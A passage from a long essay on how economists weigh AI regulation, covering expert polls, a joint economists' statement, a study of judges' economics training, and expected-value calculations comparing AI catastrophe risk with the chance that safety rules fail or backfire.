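To correct this, officials would have to predict which systems will replace people and what those people will do next, and Cochrane's complaint about ignorance applies fully to those predictions. Testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen doesn't require forecasting the labour market, so an economist can think that steering AI is hopeless and still support a safety test.

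Other economists argue more directly from harm. In the Clark Center's *Regulating AI*, a poll of prominent American economists, Oliver Hart of Harvard wrote that he saw no reason to think the market would protect people from AI's many potential harms. He wanted regulation and better corporate governance. In the same poll, Acemoglu called for more competition and much better regulation, and said that redirecting AI might mean slowing the leading companies' huge investments in data and training.

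Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize for work on markets in which one side knows more than the other, worries about private power over politics. Puresource News quotes him as saying that the "tech bros" who promote AI are also "pushing for smaller government", and that this will leave the state less able to manage the change AI brings. He compares that change to the Great Depression, when farms became much more productive but the economy had no way to move the workers they no longer needed into other jobs.

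Stiglitz's complaint suggests that lobbying can cause government failure. A company that helps to cut an agency's budget can later cite the agency's incompetence as a reason not to regulate. An economist who predicts that the agency will fail may well be right, but its failure wouldn't show that no agency could have succeeded. Christian Leuz of the University of Chicago's business school, responding on the Clark Center's European panel, doubted that anyone could slow AI effectively, but thought it would be even harder once AI companies had huge profits and lobbying power. Someone who expects capture therefore has a reason to want rules early, which is the opposite of Cochrane's advice.

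Economists who start from market failure do not necessarily have much faith in government. In a 2026 Clark Center poll on greenhouse gases, Acemoglu supported some form of regulation but called the American habit of adding more and more regulations instead of taxing carbon "highly inefficient".

### What Cowen and Krugman both signed

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. The announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR. (It also attributes to Cunningham the remark about driving in the fog, which Lichtenberg credited to Korinek.)

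The signatories said that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. They expected that many people could lose their jobs, but that people might also become much richer. They therefore argued that economists, governments and the heads of technology companies need to start working at once to understand the change and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people and benefiting society.

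Two days later, according to Axios, nearly 2,000 people had signed. They included Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate on the political left, and Tyler Cowen, who in 2023 had advised going ahead with AI development.

The organisers won such broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague. It mentions jobs and living standards but not weapons, epidemics or loss of control over AI, and it endorses no particular safety law. "Guardrails" might mean a licensing agency or a retraining scheme, so someone who opposed every frontier safety bill could consistently have signed. The statement therefore shows that many economists, including some who usually distrust government, accept that government should do something about AI. It is poor evidence of what they think about catastrophic risk. It also doesn't show how common the view is, because nobody counted the economists who declined to sign.

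The people who publicly refused to sign had different reasons. Cochrane mocked the idea of policymakers steering a technology they do not understand. The economist David Henderson, in *This Is Something*, accepted the claims about AI's power and effects but thought "steer" sounded a lot like government control. He was disappointed that Cowen had signed, and more disappointed that Cowen's colleague Alex Tabarrok had. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, wanted to know exactly what actions the statement meant. Smith's objection is the best of the three, because an economist cannot compare a regulator's likely failures with the harm it might prevent without knowing what the regulator would do.

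### What economists say when someone asks them

In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, geekway also refused to sign, and was surprised by the talk of steering because economists tend to be "more of a laissez-faire crowd". The Clark Center's polls give little support to that impression. The centre asks panels of leading economists in the United States and Europe whether they agree with short policy statements. Their answers to four statements about AI are below.

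| Statement | Panel | Agree | Disagree | Uncertain or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market deployment is a better way to assess AI's harms than trying to slow AI down | US | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Slowing AI down is a more effective way to assess its harms than market deployment | Europe | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| Antitrust investigations of the dominant AI firms are likely to promote competition and innovation | US | 13 | 7 | 18 |
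| US antitrust investigations of the dominant AI firms are warranted | Europe | 30 | 1 | 8 |

Only 8 of the 38 Americans preferred to release AI and see what happened. Not all of the 11 who disagreed wanted a slowdown. The climate economist William Nordhaus wrote that he favoured neither option and that AI needed oversight. David Autor of MIT remarked that not every dangerous product should go on sale before anyone assesses its risks. Bengt Holmström, also of MIT, disagreed too but added that governments should avoid overbearing regulation.

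Most panellists who explained their doubts about a slowdown thought it would not work or would only hand the lead to other countries. Steven Kaplan of Chicago's business school expected people to experiment with AI whatever the rules were. Robert Shimer, also at Chicago, feared that if the United States slowed down, researchers elsewhere would build the leading systems, perhaps with greater harm. Only Leuz mentioned lobbying, and he meant lobbying by the companies. Comments were optional and short, so this is weak evidence, but regulatory capture does not seem to be the first thing most economists think of.

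Only Silvana Tenreyro of the London School of Economics mentioned existential risk, citing work by Stanford economist Chad Jones as her reason for wanting to slow AI down.

Support for intervention was much stronger where the market failure was familiar. Economists have studied monopoly for more than a century, and 30 of the 39 Europeans backed antitrust investigations. On greenhouse gases, David Cutler of Harvard observed that all textbooks teach about externalities, and Chad Syverson of Chicago thought the only argument should be about the size of the harm and the best way to correct it. Darrell Duffie of Stanford argued on risk-management grounds that it would be wrong to gamble on the damage being small, because there is only one Earth and probably no second chance. The same argument could apply to a catastrophe caused by AI, but he recorded no opinion on whether to slow AI.

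Kaplan's doubts about government regulation extended from climate to AI. He was confident that American greenhouse gas rules had cost more than they were worth, because the Environmental Protection Agency had exaggerated the benefits and understated the costs. He may be right, but other economists with the same training, including Syverson at the same school, did not draw the same general lesson.

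Economists on the Clark Center's European panel raised more concrete worries when asked about an actual law, the European Union's AI Act. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said he had read part of the act and thought its complexity might drive some entrepreneurs abroad. Luis Garicano thought its effect on European technology firms was probably negative. Leuz said that restrictions can be right even if they put firms at a disadvantage, provided the activity has substantial externalities or risks.

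More recent surveys have mostly covered other topics. The 2026 AI poll listed in the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* concerned unemployment, earnings and the returns to education. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed groups including 69 leading economists and 52 AI specialists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also liked broader ones such as a job guarantee. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

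None of these surveys asked economists about incident reports, audits or prior approval, so the share who would support a law like SB 53 is unknown. Comparisons with other groups are also rough, because economists have not answered the same questions. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) found that computer science professors at leading American universities preferred a new federal department or a global regulator to leaving AI to Congress, the White House or companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that in 2026, 65 per cent of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Economists may well be more cautious about regulation than both groups.

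### Two weeks of economics for judges

The polls show that economics training does not reliably make people distrust regulation, but it could still push them in that direction. The best evidence that it can is *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), a study of American judges that has since been published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

From 1976 to 1998 a centre founded by Henry Manne, a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, ran a two-week economics course for federal judges. Business-friendly foundations and corporations paid for much of it, including the beachside hotel. Milton Friedman lectured on the course, as did Harold Demsetz, who had coined the term "nirvana approach". James Buchanan taught on follow-up courses. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

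Ash and colleagues compared attending judges with one another, because judges who never went already differed from those who did. They measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to colleagues on the same court who had gone earlier or would go later. For about ten years the course had more applicants than places, and the organisers admitted judges in order of application, so the exact year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had just attended were unlikely to be hearing different kinds of cases from their colleagues.

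After the course, appeals judges became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency. They also used more economics vocabulary in their opinions. In a much smaller set of hand-classified cases, judges voted more conservatively on labour and regulation but not on other subjects.

That is a large effect for two weeks of teaching, but there are reasons to treat it carefully. In some versions of the analysis, the judges' votes on these agencies were already shifting during the three years before they attended, so Ash and colleagues could not rule out that some judges enrolled because their views were changing. In other versions, the earlier shift disappears and the effect remains. The effect does not hold up when courts and years with more cases are given more weight. Votes against an agency are also an imperfect measure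 of distrust, because they would apparently include votes for environmental groups that had sued the agency for being too lenient.

The particular economics the judges learned may matter more than the fact that they studied economics. George Priest, who taught on the course, recalled that Manne gave the liberal economists topics far from their own. Paul Samuelson could choose his topic, but he usually lectured on personal investment. After the course, the judges' opinions contained more economic concepts but no more statistical language, and possibly less. The judges had learned to ask about incentives and hidden costs, but they seem not to have become any keener on measuring them, and an argument that AI rules will backfire needs both.

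Other studies that Ash and colleagues list also suggest the effect depends on what people are taught. Economics students share less of their potential lottery winnings and are more willing to put profit first in business problems. But in an experiment by Stefanie Stantcheva, people who watched a short video about the trade-off between redistribution and efficiency became more supportive of progressive taxes.

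The course drew on the law and economics of the 1970s, which relied on simple models of prices, and Ash and colleagues expect that a course based on recent research would be quite different. A doctorate in economics also takes years and covers market failure in detail. The study therefore shows that a short course with a particular slant can move experienced professionals against regulators, but not that a full training in economics does the same.

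### Who becomes an economist, and who gets heard

People who already distrust government may be more likely to choose economics, or a department where colleagues share their views. Of the five MIT economists who answered the Clark Center's question about market deployment, four disagreed with the statement and one agreed. Of the seven at the University of Chicago, two agreed, one disagreed and four were undecided. These numbers are tiny, but none of the four MIT economists who disagreed earned his doctorate there, while Richard Schmalensee, who agreed, did. If the difference between the departments is real, it probably comes more from whom they hire than from what they teach.

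Political outlook is hard to separate from training. Outlook alone cannot explain the judges' results, because the party of the president who appointed a judge does not change during a two-week course. Among economists the two could reinforce each other, since a student who arrives with libertarian sympathies will find Stigler and Buchanan more convincing than a classmate without them. The Clark Center does not ask its panellists about their politics, and the statement that Krugman and Cowen both signed is too vague to show how much politics matters.

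Employers may matter mainly because they decide who gets heard. Cochrane and Henderson both work at the Hoover Institution, and Lyons wrote for the American Enterprise Institute. Cowen runs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, which now also houses the centre behind the judges' course. A week after the economists' statement appeared, Ryan Bourne wrote in *That Economists' Statement About AI* that he had interviewed Cochrane about it for the Cato Institute's podcast.

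None of this shows that anyone changed their mind to please an employer. An institution committed to free markets can hire people who already agree with it and give them the time and the audience to say so. If 10 economists in every 100 started out strongly expecting government intervention to fail and each wrote ten articles a year about AI, while the other 90 wrote one each, the 10 would produce 100 of the 190 articles. A reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that most economists agreed with those 10.

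Money from AI companies is a separate concern. In an article for The Free Press in June 2026, Cowen criticised a government order that had led Anthropic to withdraw a new model, and disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. The disclosure matters because he was defending the interests of a company he advises. But he had opposed slowing AI down in 2023 and has since become more open to government involvement, so the tie does not obviously explain his views.

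Not all economists with such ties oppose government action. Korinek, who helped to organise the July statement, was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, and the chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI both signed it. But because the statement names no rule, it places no burden on AI companies, and signing it is weak evidence that an economist would support a rule that did.

Many of the best-known arguments in this debate come from people who aren't economists. Ball is a policy analyst, and Lyons and Stout are lawyers. On the other side, Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and Aaronson is a computer scientist. People can learn the public choice case against AI rules as easily from a blog post as from a graduate seminar, but a blog post is less likely to cover market failure as well.

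## How to weigh a failing regulator against the size of the risk

Someone who expects regulators to fail can still support a safety rule if the danger is large enough and the rule would reduce it on average. Simple algebra shows when this is true.

Let p be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if there is no rule, and L the size of the loss. A rule can turn out in three ways. With chance s it works and cuts the risk by a share r. With chance b it backfires and raises the risk by a share k. Otherwise it leaves the risk unchanged. Whatever happens it costs C, which includes paperwork, delays, lost innovation and any favours that lobbyists obtain. On average the rule lowers the risk by the share sr − bk, its net effect, so it is worth having if

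pL(sr − bk) > C

Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, and a rule has a 50 per cent chance of cutting it by a fifth and a 10 per cent chance of raising it by a fifth. Then sr is 0.10 and bk is 0.02, so the expected proportional reduction is 0.08. On average the rule lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 9.2 per cent, and the government should adopt it if that reduction is worth more than the rule costs.

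If sr is larger than bk, the rule's expected benefit grows with the risk, so it exceeds any fixed cost once the risk is large enough. If bk is larger than sr, the rule does harm on average, and the harm grows with the risk.

Supporters of a rule therefore have to answer complaints about its drawbacks differently from predictions that it will backfire. Lyons's barriers to new competitors are a drawback, as is Ball's idle agency that starts policing school tutors. A reader can accept both arguments and still want the rule because she thinks the catastrophe would be far worse. That reply does not work against 1a3orn's story about Alice, whose company takes her off the search for dangerous abilities to do paperwork. Supporters of such a rule have to show that it would reduce the risk more than it increases it.

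Economists often predict that a captured rule will achieve nothing, which implies a low s but not a high b. Suppose a rule has a 5 per cent chance of cutting a 10 per cent risk by a fifth, and no chance of backfiring. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.1 of a percentage point, which amounts to 340,000 lives saved if the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans. An economist could be 95 per cent sure that the rule would do nothing and still think it well worth adopting. But if the rule also had a 6 per cent chance of raising the risk by a fifth, it would do more harm than good on average.

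A rule can also create a new danger that doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Richard Ngo, for example, fears that strict control of AI could lead to totalitarian government. Suppose a strict regime cuts the risk from AI by a tenth but adds a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny is as bad as extinction. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent would expect the regime to remove 1 percentage point of risk and add 2, while someone who puts it at 80 per cent would expect it to remove 8 and add 2. They could therefore agree about everything the government would do and still disagree about whether to support the regime. Commenting on Tabarrok's essay, Ngo wrote that people with these two estimates used to be natural allies, but that the regulation the more pessimistic ones want may have ended the alliance.

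### What a year's delay might cost

Suppose L is 1, meaning everyone now alive dies, and the harm from a pause is measured on the same scale. In an exchange with Kokotajlo below Tabarrok's essay, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett proposed a figure for the harm from a one-year pause. Before the Covid pandemic, about 0.7 per cent of people died each year. If AI would have saved them, delaying it by a year means losing 0.7 per cent of the people now alive.

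Barnett's figure assumes that AI would end nearly all death as soon as it arrived. This is very optimistic, since new drugs need trials and factories and have to reach poor countries. If AI prevented only half of the deaths in its first year, the figure would fall to 0.35 per cent. But the figure also leaves out the income people would lose during a pause, and it assumes a one-year pause would end after a year. It counts every death equally and gives no weight to people not yet born.

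Suppose, for illustration, that a pause has a 30 per cent chance of working, which would lower the risk by a tenth, and a 10 per cent chance of backfiring, which would raise it by a tenth. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.03 minus 0.01, or 0.02. The pause is worth having only if the chance of catastrophe is above 35 per cent, which is the cost of 0.7 per cent divided by 0.02. If the chance of backfiring is also 30 per cent, the expected reduction is zero and no risk is large enough to justify the pause.

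Now suppose a disclosure rule has the same 30 per cent chance of working and 10 per cent chance of backfiring, but changes the risk by only a hundredth in either direction. Its net effect is 0.002. If it costs 0.001 per cent of L, it breaks even when the risk is 0.5 per cent.

| Rule | Chance of working | Chance of backfiring | Net effect | Cost | Worth having if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
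| One-year pause | 30% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.7% | 35% |
| One-year pause | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.7% | Never |
| Disclosure rule | 30% | 10% | 0.002 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Someone could therefore reject the pause and accept the disclosure rule without changing their view of how often governments fail. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. At either estimate, the disclosure rule in the example easily passes and the pause easily fails.

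The assumed cost of the disclosure rule is also high. American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, so a cost equal to 0.001 per cent of all American lives is about 34 billion dollars. If the rule cost 340 million dollars instead, it would break even at a risk of 0.005 per cent. Critics would then have a stronger case arguing that disclosure does no good than that it costs too much.

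Kokotajlo rejected the assumption that a pause would change the risk by only a tenth. He guessed that a one-year pause would raise the chance of a good outcome by at least 10 percentage points if it came just as developers were about to build AI as capable as people. He thought such a pause would provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year one. Because a gain of 10 points far exceeds a loss of 0.7, he thought the pause would make sense even for the sake of an elderly relative who might otherwise die of cancer. His timing also partly addresses Hanson's objection that people cannot learn to control systems that do not exist yet.

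Barnett put the chance of catastrophe at not much more than 10 per cent, so he thought hardly any policy could lower it by 10 percentage points. At that level of risk, a pause would need a net effect of 0.07 to be worthwhile, more than three times the effect in the example. He found this plausible, but he was sceptical of people's explanations of how a pause would make AI safer.

Another reader, Amalthea, pointed out that the relevant number is the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI is built, not the overall chance. If the overall chance is 10 per cent and the chance that anyone builds such AI is 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe once someone is about to build it is 20 per cent. A pause at that moment would need a net effect of only 0.035.

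Kokotajlo agreed that 0.7 per cent was the threshold to exceed for people who care mostly about those now alive. He and Barnett still disagreed mainly about how much safety researchers could achieve in a year, which is a question about AI research, not government. They also differed somewhat over L, because Barnett thought that AI systems with goals of their own would probably have moral value, and people who believe that should count human extinction as a smaller loss than Kokotajlo does.

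### Economists who have done similar calculations

Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has written two papers that weigh the dangers of AI against its cost or benefits. In the earlier one, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how long people should use a technology that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Americans value a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should start using the technology. As they grow richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

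How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction has reached 33 per cent. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and an accumulated risk of 4 per cent. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the danger is equivalent to a loss of 12 per cent from the beginning, and they should not start at all.

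The result therefore depends heavily on a yearly risk that nobody knows. Jones says the two values are "completely made up". He also observes that AI is most likely to threaten people's existence if it is powerful enough to make them very rich. In the formula, p and C therefore tend to rise together, so someone who thinks the risk is large should also expect a pause to be expensive.

Jones also found that people should accept much larger risks if AI would lengthen their lives. Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have plenty, but extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way. Barnett's 0.7 per cent rests on the same idea. An Effective Altruism Forum post also called *'The AI Dilemma'* extends Jones's model to temporary pauses. In August 2025, its author announced that a programming error had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

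In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, a person should be willing to pay 100,000 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. That is more than a year's GDP per person, or about 5 per cent of GDP a year for two decades. The calculation ignores future generations and assumes that the money would remove the whole risk.

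Jones then allows for less effective spending. He starts with a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time and assumes that no amount of money can remove more than half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

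These figures appear to be much too high. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about 134,000 dollars. In Jones's model, it would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about 33,000 dollars at 10 million dollars a life. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to subtract the cost of one year's spending when people would pay for ten. If all ten years count, the best amount to spend on a 1 per cent risk is zero under his main assumptions, and spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above roughly 2.5 per cent. Someone who accepts the survey's median of 5 or 10 per cent should still want to spend money on safety, but someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent should not, unless the money would do more good than Jones assumes.

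*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates the largest chance of immediate extinction that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for much faster growth. In one of its main cases, AI raises growth from 1.75 per cent a year to 30 per cent, and the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. If risk aversion is 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 per cent. If it is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit falls to 0.28 per cent. (Their text prints 0.0028 per cent, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent.) If it is 2, the limit is about 0.001 per cent.

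The highest of these limits is about 40,000 times the lowest, and the gap comes only from different assumptions about how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists usually estimate risk aversion from ordinary choices, such as how much people save, and Growiec and Prettner warn that those choices may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction. The discount rate also leads to strange results. With risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as this happened at least 196 years after it took over.

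In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, published in his pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, Pethokoukis (2025) makes some fair objections. He points out that nobody can prove the assumptions about risk aversion, and that small changes to them produce different advice. He also thinks Growiec and Prettner are too dismissive of pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent.

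Delaying AI would also delay any help it could give against other extinction risks, but that harm is probably small. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which put the risk of extinction by 2100 from everything except AI at about 7 per cent. Even if AI removed all of that risk, the reduction would be less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, compared with Barnett's 0.7. Pethokoukis himself thinks a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be justified.

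Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly industries should adopt a new technology. In their example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will reveal the technology to be harmful. If the disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology by then cannot stop using it. A disaster becomes less likely with each year that passes without one, so the best plan is to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others gradually. If the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, all industries should be using the new technology after about 40 years.

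If the new technology instead grows by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a more capable technology should be adopted more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each industry, or banning it from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

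Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends partly on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. Hanson and Cochrane would reject this assumption. If people learn mainly from use, slow adoption also slows the learning. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something and say this could justify trying the technology in a few industries first.

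None of these models includes a regulator that fails. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, officials know enough about the damage in each industry to set the right tax, and nobody lobbies them. In Jones's 2025 model, spending may fail to reduce the risk but never raises it. Growiec and Prettner come closest to considering politics. They warn that a few political leaders or chief executives may decide whether to deploy AI, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks. But they model this by lowering the planner's risk aversion, and the planner still carries out the decision perfectly.

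These economists all assume that b is zero in the formula. Their calculations are a good response to the objection that safety costs too much, although the answer still depends on the size of the risk, but they don't address the objection that safety rules will backfire. They compare an imperfect market with an ideal planner, which Demsetz called the nirvana approach.

### Which numbers the sceptics leave out

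The economist James Broughel comes closer than most sceptics to setting out the whole comparison in *Rules for Robots*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. Broughel wants regulators to show that a problem exists, define the result they want, list several ways of achieving it, and rank them. One of his ranking methods is risk-risk analysis, which compares the dangers a rule reduces with those it increases. For example, a rule that makes energy more expensive can harm people's health.

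He applies this to existential risk by comparing prevention, which means bans, licences and other controls, with resilience, which relies on markets and the wealth they create. He accepts that prevention may sometimes work better, but warns that pausing AI could hold back well-intentioned developers and give the advantage to terrorists or rogue states. He says the two possibilities "must be weighed against one another". They correspond to s and b, but he doesn't estimate either.

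Broughel instead counts scenarios. He considers eight combinations of how dangerous advanced AI is and how feasible a policy would be. Resilience is better in four and prevention is never clearly better, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But counting scenarios gives a harmless AI as much weight as a catastrophic one. A homeowner who counted scenarios this way might never buy fire insurance, because it wastes money whenever the house does not burn down.

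The table summarises how the five economists and commentators treat each part of the comparison in the works already described.

| Critic | Chance of catastrophe | Could a rule reduce it? | Could a rule increase it? | Cost of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Very low for a sudden takeover | Hard to do before the real systems exist | Little said | Progress might stop altogether |
| Cowen | Unknowable | No prospect of an international agreement | Little said | Lost benefits, and waiting for a Chinese version |
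| Cochrane | Not estimated | Only once people understand the problem | Little said | Lost benefits and censorship |
| Tabarrok | Not estimated | Governments lack the incentive | Yes, by favouring the most dangerous uses | Favours to interest groups |
| Broughel | Unclear | Unproven | Yes, by holding back careful developers | Lost wealth and innovation |

None of the five estimates the chance of catastrophe or the chance that a rule would fail. Hanson gives a historical reason for thinking the danger is small. He writes on Overcoming Bias that impressive machines have set off a burst of alarm about automation roughly every 30 years since the 1930s, and that the people who expected rapid change were wrong each time. They mostly feared job losses, so their mistakes are weak evidence about epidemics or loss of control.

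Hanson, Cowen and Cochrane mainly argue that rules are expensive and unlikely to work. Even if they are right, an inexpensive rule can be worth having when the risk is substantial, so they need to estimate the risk before rejecting such a rule. Tabarrok and Broughel don't need an estimate if they can show that a rule would add more risk than it removed. But Tabarrok has not shown this, and Broughel's worry about careful developers applies mainly to a pause or a ban.

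### Reasons for refusing to calculate

The sceptics have considered the argument that a large enough disaster can justify regulation even if it is unlikely, and they object to it. Hanson complains that people who fear AI rely on a kind of Pascal's wager, in which any tiny risk of disaster could justify large cuts in progress. Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth more than anything they would give up. Broughel calls the AI version "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which someone hands over his money because a mugger promises an absurdly large reward. He thinks cost-benefit analysis can mislead governments about existential risks by favouring vast spending on very unlikely events.

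This is a good objection if L has no limit. Some philosophers, known as longtermists, count the trillions of people who might live in the future, so even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh everything else. Shulman and Thornley accept that this argument goes too far for a democratic government, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. But they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis alone is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

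When L includes only people now alive, tiny risks no longer dominate the calculation. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 340 million Americans amounts to about a third of one expected death, so removing it is worth 3.4 million dollars, and no government would halt an industry for that. Removing a 1 per cent chance is worth 34 trillion dollars. The survey's median estimates are 5 or 10 per cent, and people who think those are far too high should give their own estimates.

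Instead of the calculation, Broughel demands evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed remedy works. He is right to insist on evidence about the remedy, because a harmful rule does more damage when the risk is large. Direct evidence of extinction would come too late, but governments can test for parts of the danger, such as whether a model helps people make dangerous pathogens. Broughel agrees that legal restrictions are reasonable if certain AI software is likely to make such pathogens easy to produce.

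In general, he would require a disaster to be "fairly likely", devastating and irreversible before imposing strict oversight. Requiring it to be fairly likely is sensible for an expensive ban, because the risk needed to justify a policy rises with its cost. The same requirement would be much too demanding for a rule that costs a few hundred million dollars.

Hanson's second reason for refusing the calculation is his fear that slowing AI down could prevent progress that people who favor a slowdown assume would still happen later. By his account, for 70 years frightened regulators have kept nuclear power from reaching most of its potential, and they have mostly stopped other promising technologies rather than slowing them.

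This is the best objection to a pause because it changes the expected loss from pausing. Suppose a one-year pause has a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent, and that losing advanced AI forever would be a fifth as bad as everyone's death. That adds 1 percentage point to Barnett's figure of 0.7 per cent for the loss from a pause. With the same net effect of 0.02, the pause now breaks even at a risk of 85 per cent instead of 35. Hanson's fear therefore belongs in the calculation and doesn't justify skipping it. It also hardly affects the case for a disclosure rule, which would not halt development.

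Cowen's reason is that nobody can know the odds, but a government can decide on a rule without knowing them exactly. In the example, it only has to judge whether the risk is above 0.5 per cent to decide on the disclosure rule, and whether it is above 35 per cent to decide on the pause. Someone who accepts the example's other numbers and still rejects the disclosure rule is acting as if the risk were below 0.5 per cent, which may be correct but is a judgement about the odds.

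Uncertainty about whether a rule would do more good than harm is harder to deal with, because even an exact figure for the risk would not help. This is another reason to start with cheap, reversible rules that produce information.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, suggested another explanation in his 2023 essay *The Dial of Progress*. He was puzzled that Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, whom he admires, made such weak arguments about extinction. His theory is that they think the public can only choose between more progress and less, as if turning a single dial. On this view, any warning about AI also makes it harder to build houses and power stations or develop new medicines. A narrow rule against extinction would be ideal, but the public cannot manage anything so precise, and trying would produce restrictions that slow everything and miss the real danger.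 Someone who believed this would support progress in general and not worry much about whether each argument was sound.

Mowshowitz thinks this is partly true, and says that if there were only one dial, he would turn it up as far as it goes. But he thinks careful exceptions are possible. During the pandemic, most people argued for either more restrictions or fewer, yet advice on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings gradually became more sensible because some people kept insisting on the details. He proposed that people who fear AI campaign for faster progress in housing, energy and medicine, and that optimists in return help design narrow AI rules instead of declaring them impossible.

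His account of Cowen's and Andreessen's motives is guesswork. If the single dial did exist, though, it would be a cost and would belong in C. If campaigning for the disclosure rule led to stricter rules elsewhere, and this raised the disclosure rule's total cost tenfold, the rule would break even at a risk of 5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. Ball makes a single exception, for catastrophic misuse, which is some evidence that people can keep the issues separate.

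## What safety regulation has done in other industries

Lawmakers have passed too few AI safety rules to measure how often such rules work or backfire, so economists' expectations of government failure have to be based on other industries. Critics of AI rules usually cite medicines, cars, nuclear power and environmental reviews, while supporters cite clean air, leaded petrol, the ozone layer and aviation. Each side has picked cases that suit it, and later research has changed some of the best-known findings.

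### Medicines that arrived late

In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, before selling it. Sam Peltzman's classic 1973 study of this law used data from the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a critical account of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), his model predicted about 41 a year, but the actual average was 16.

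Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if all of them were ineffective. Peltzman therefore checked whether the share of ineffective drugs on the market fell after 1962, and found little sign that it had.

The law probably does not explain the whole fall. Economists who later used Britain as a comparison found that the productivity of drug research fell there too, though by less. Delays also depended on who ran the FDA. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* criticizes the FDA for approving none of the new drugs for high blood pressure that reached British patients between 1963 and 1973, but adds that new managers later cleared the backlog.

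Recent evidence suggests that drug approval can be too slow. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* finds that when the government made it easier to sell generic drugs after 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. It also finds that the fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits.

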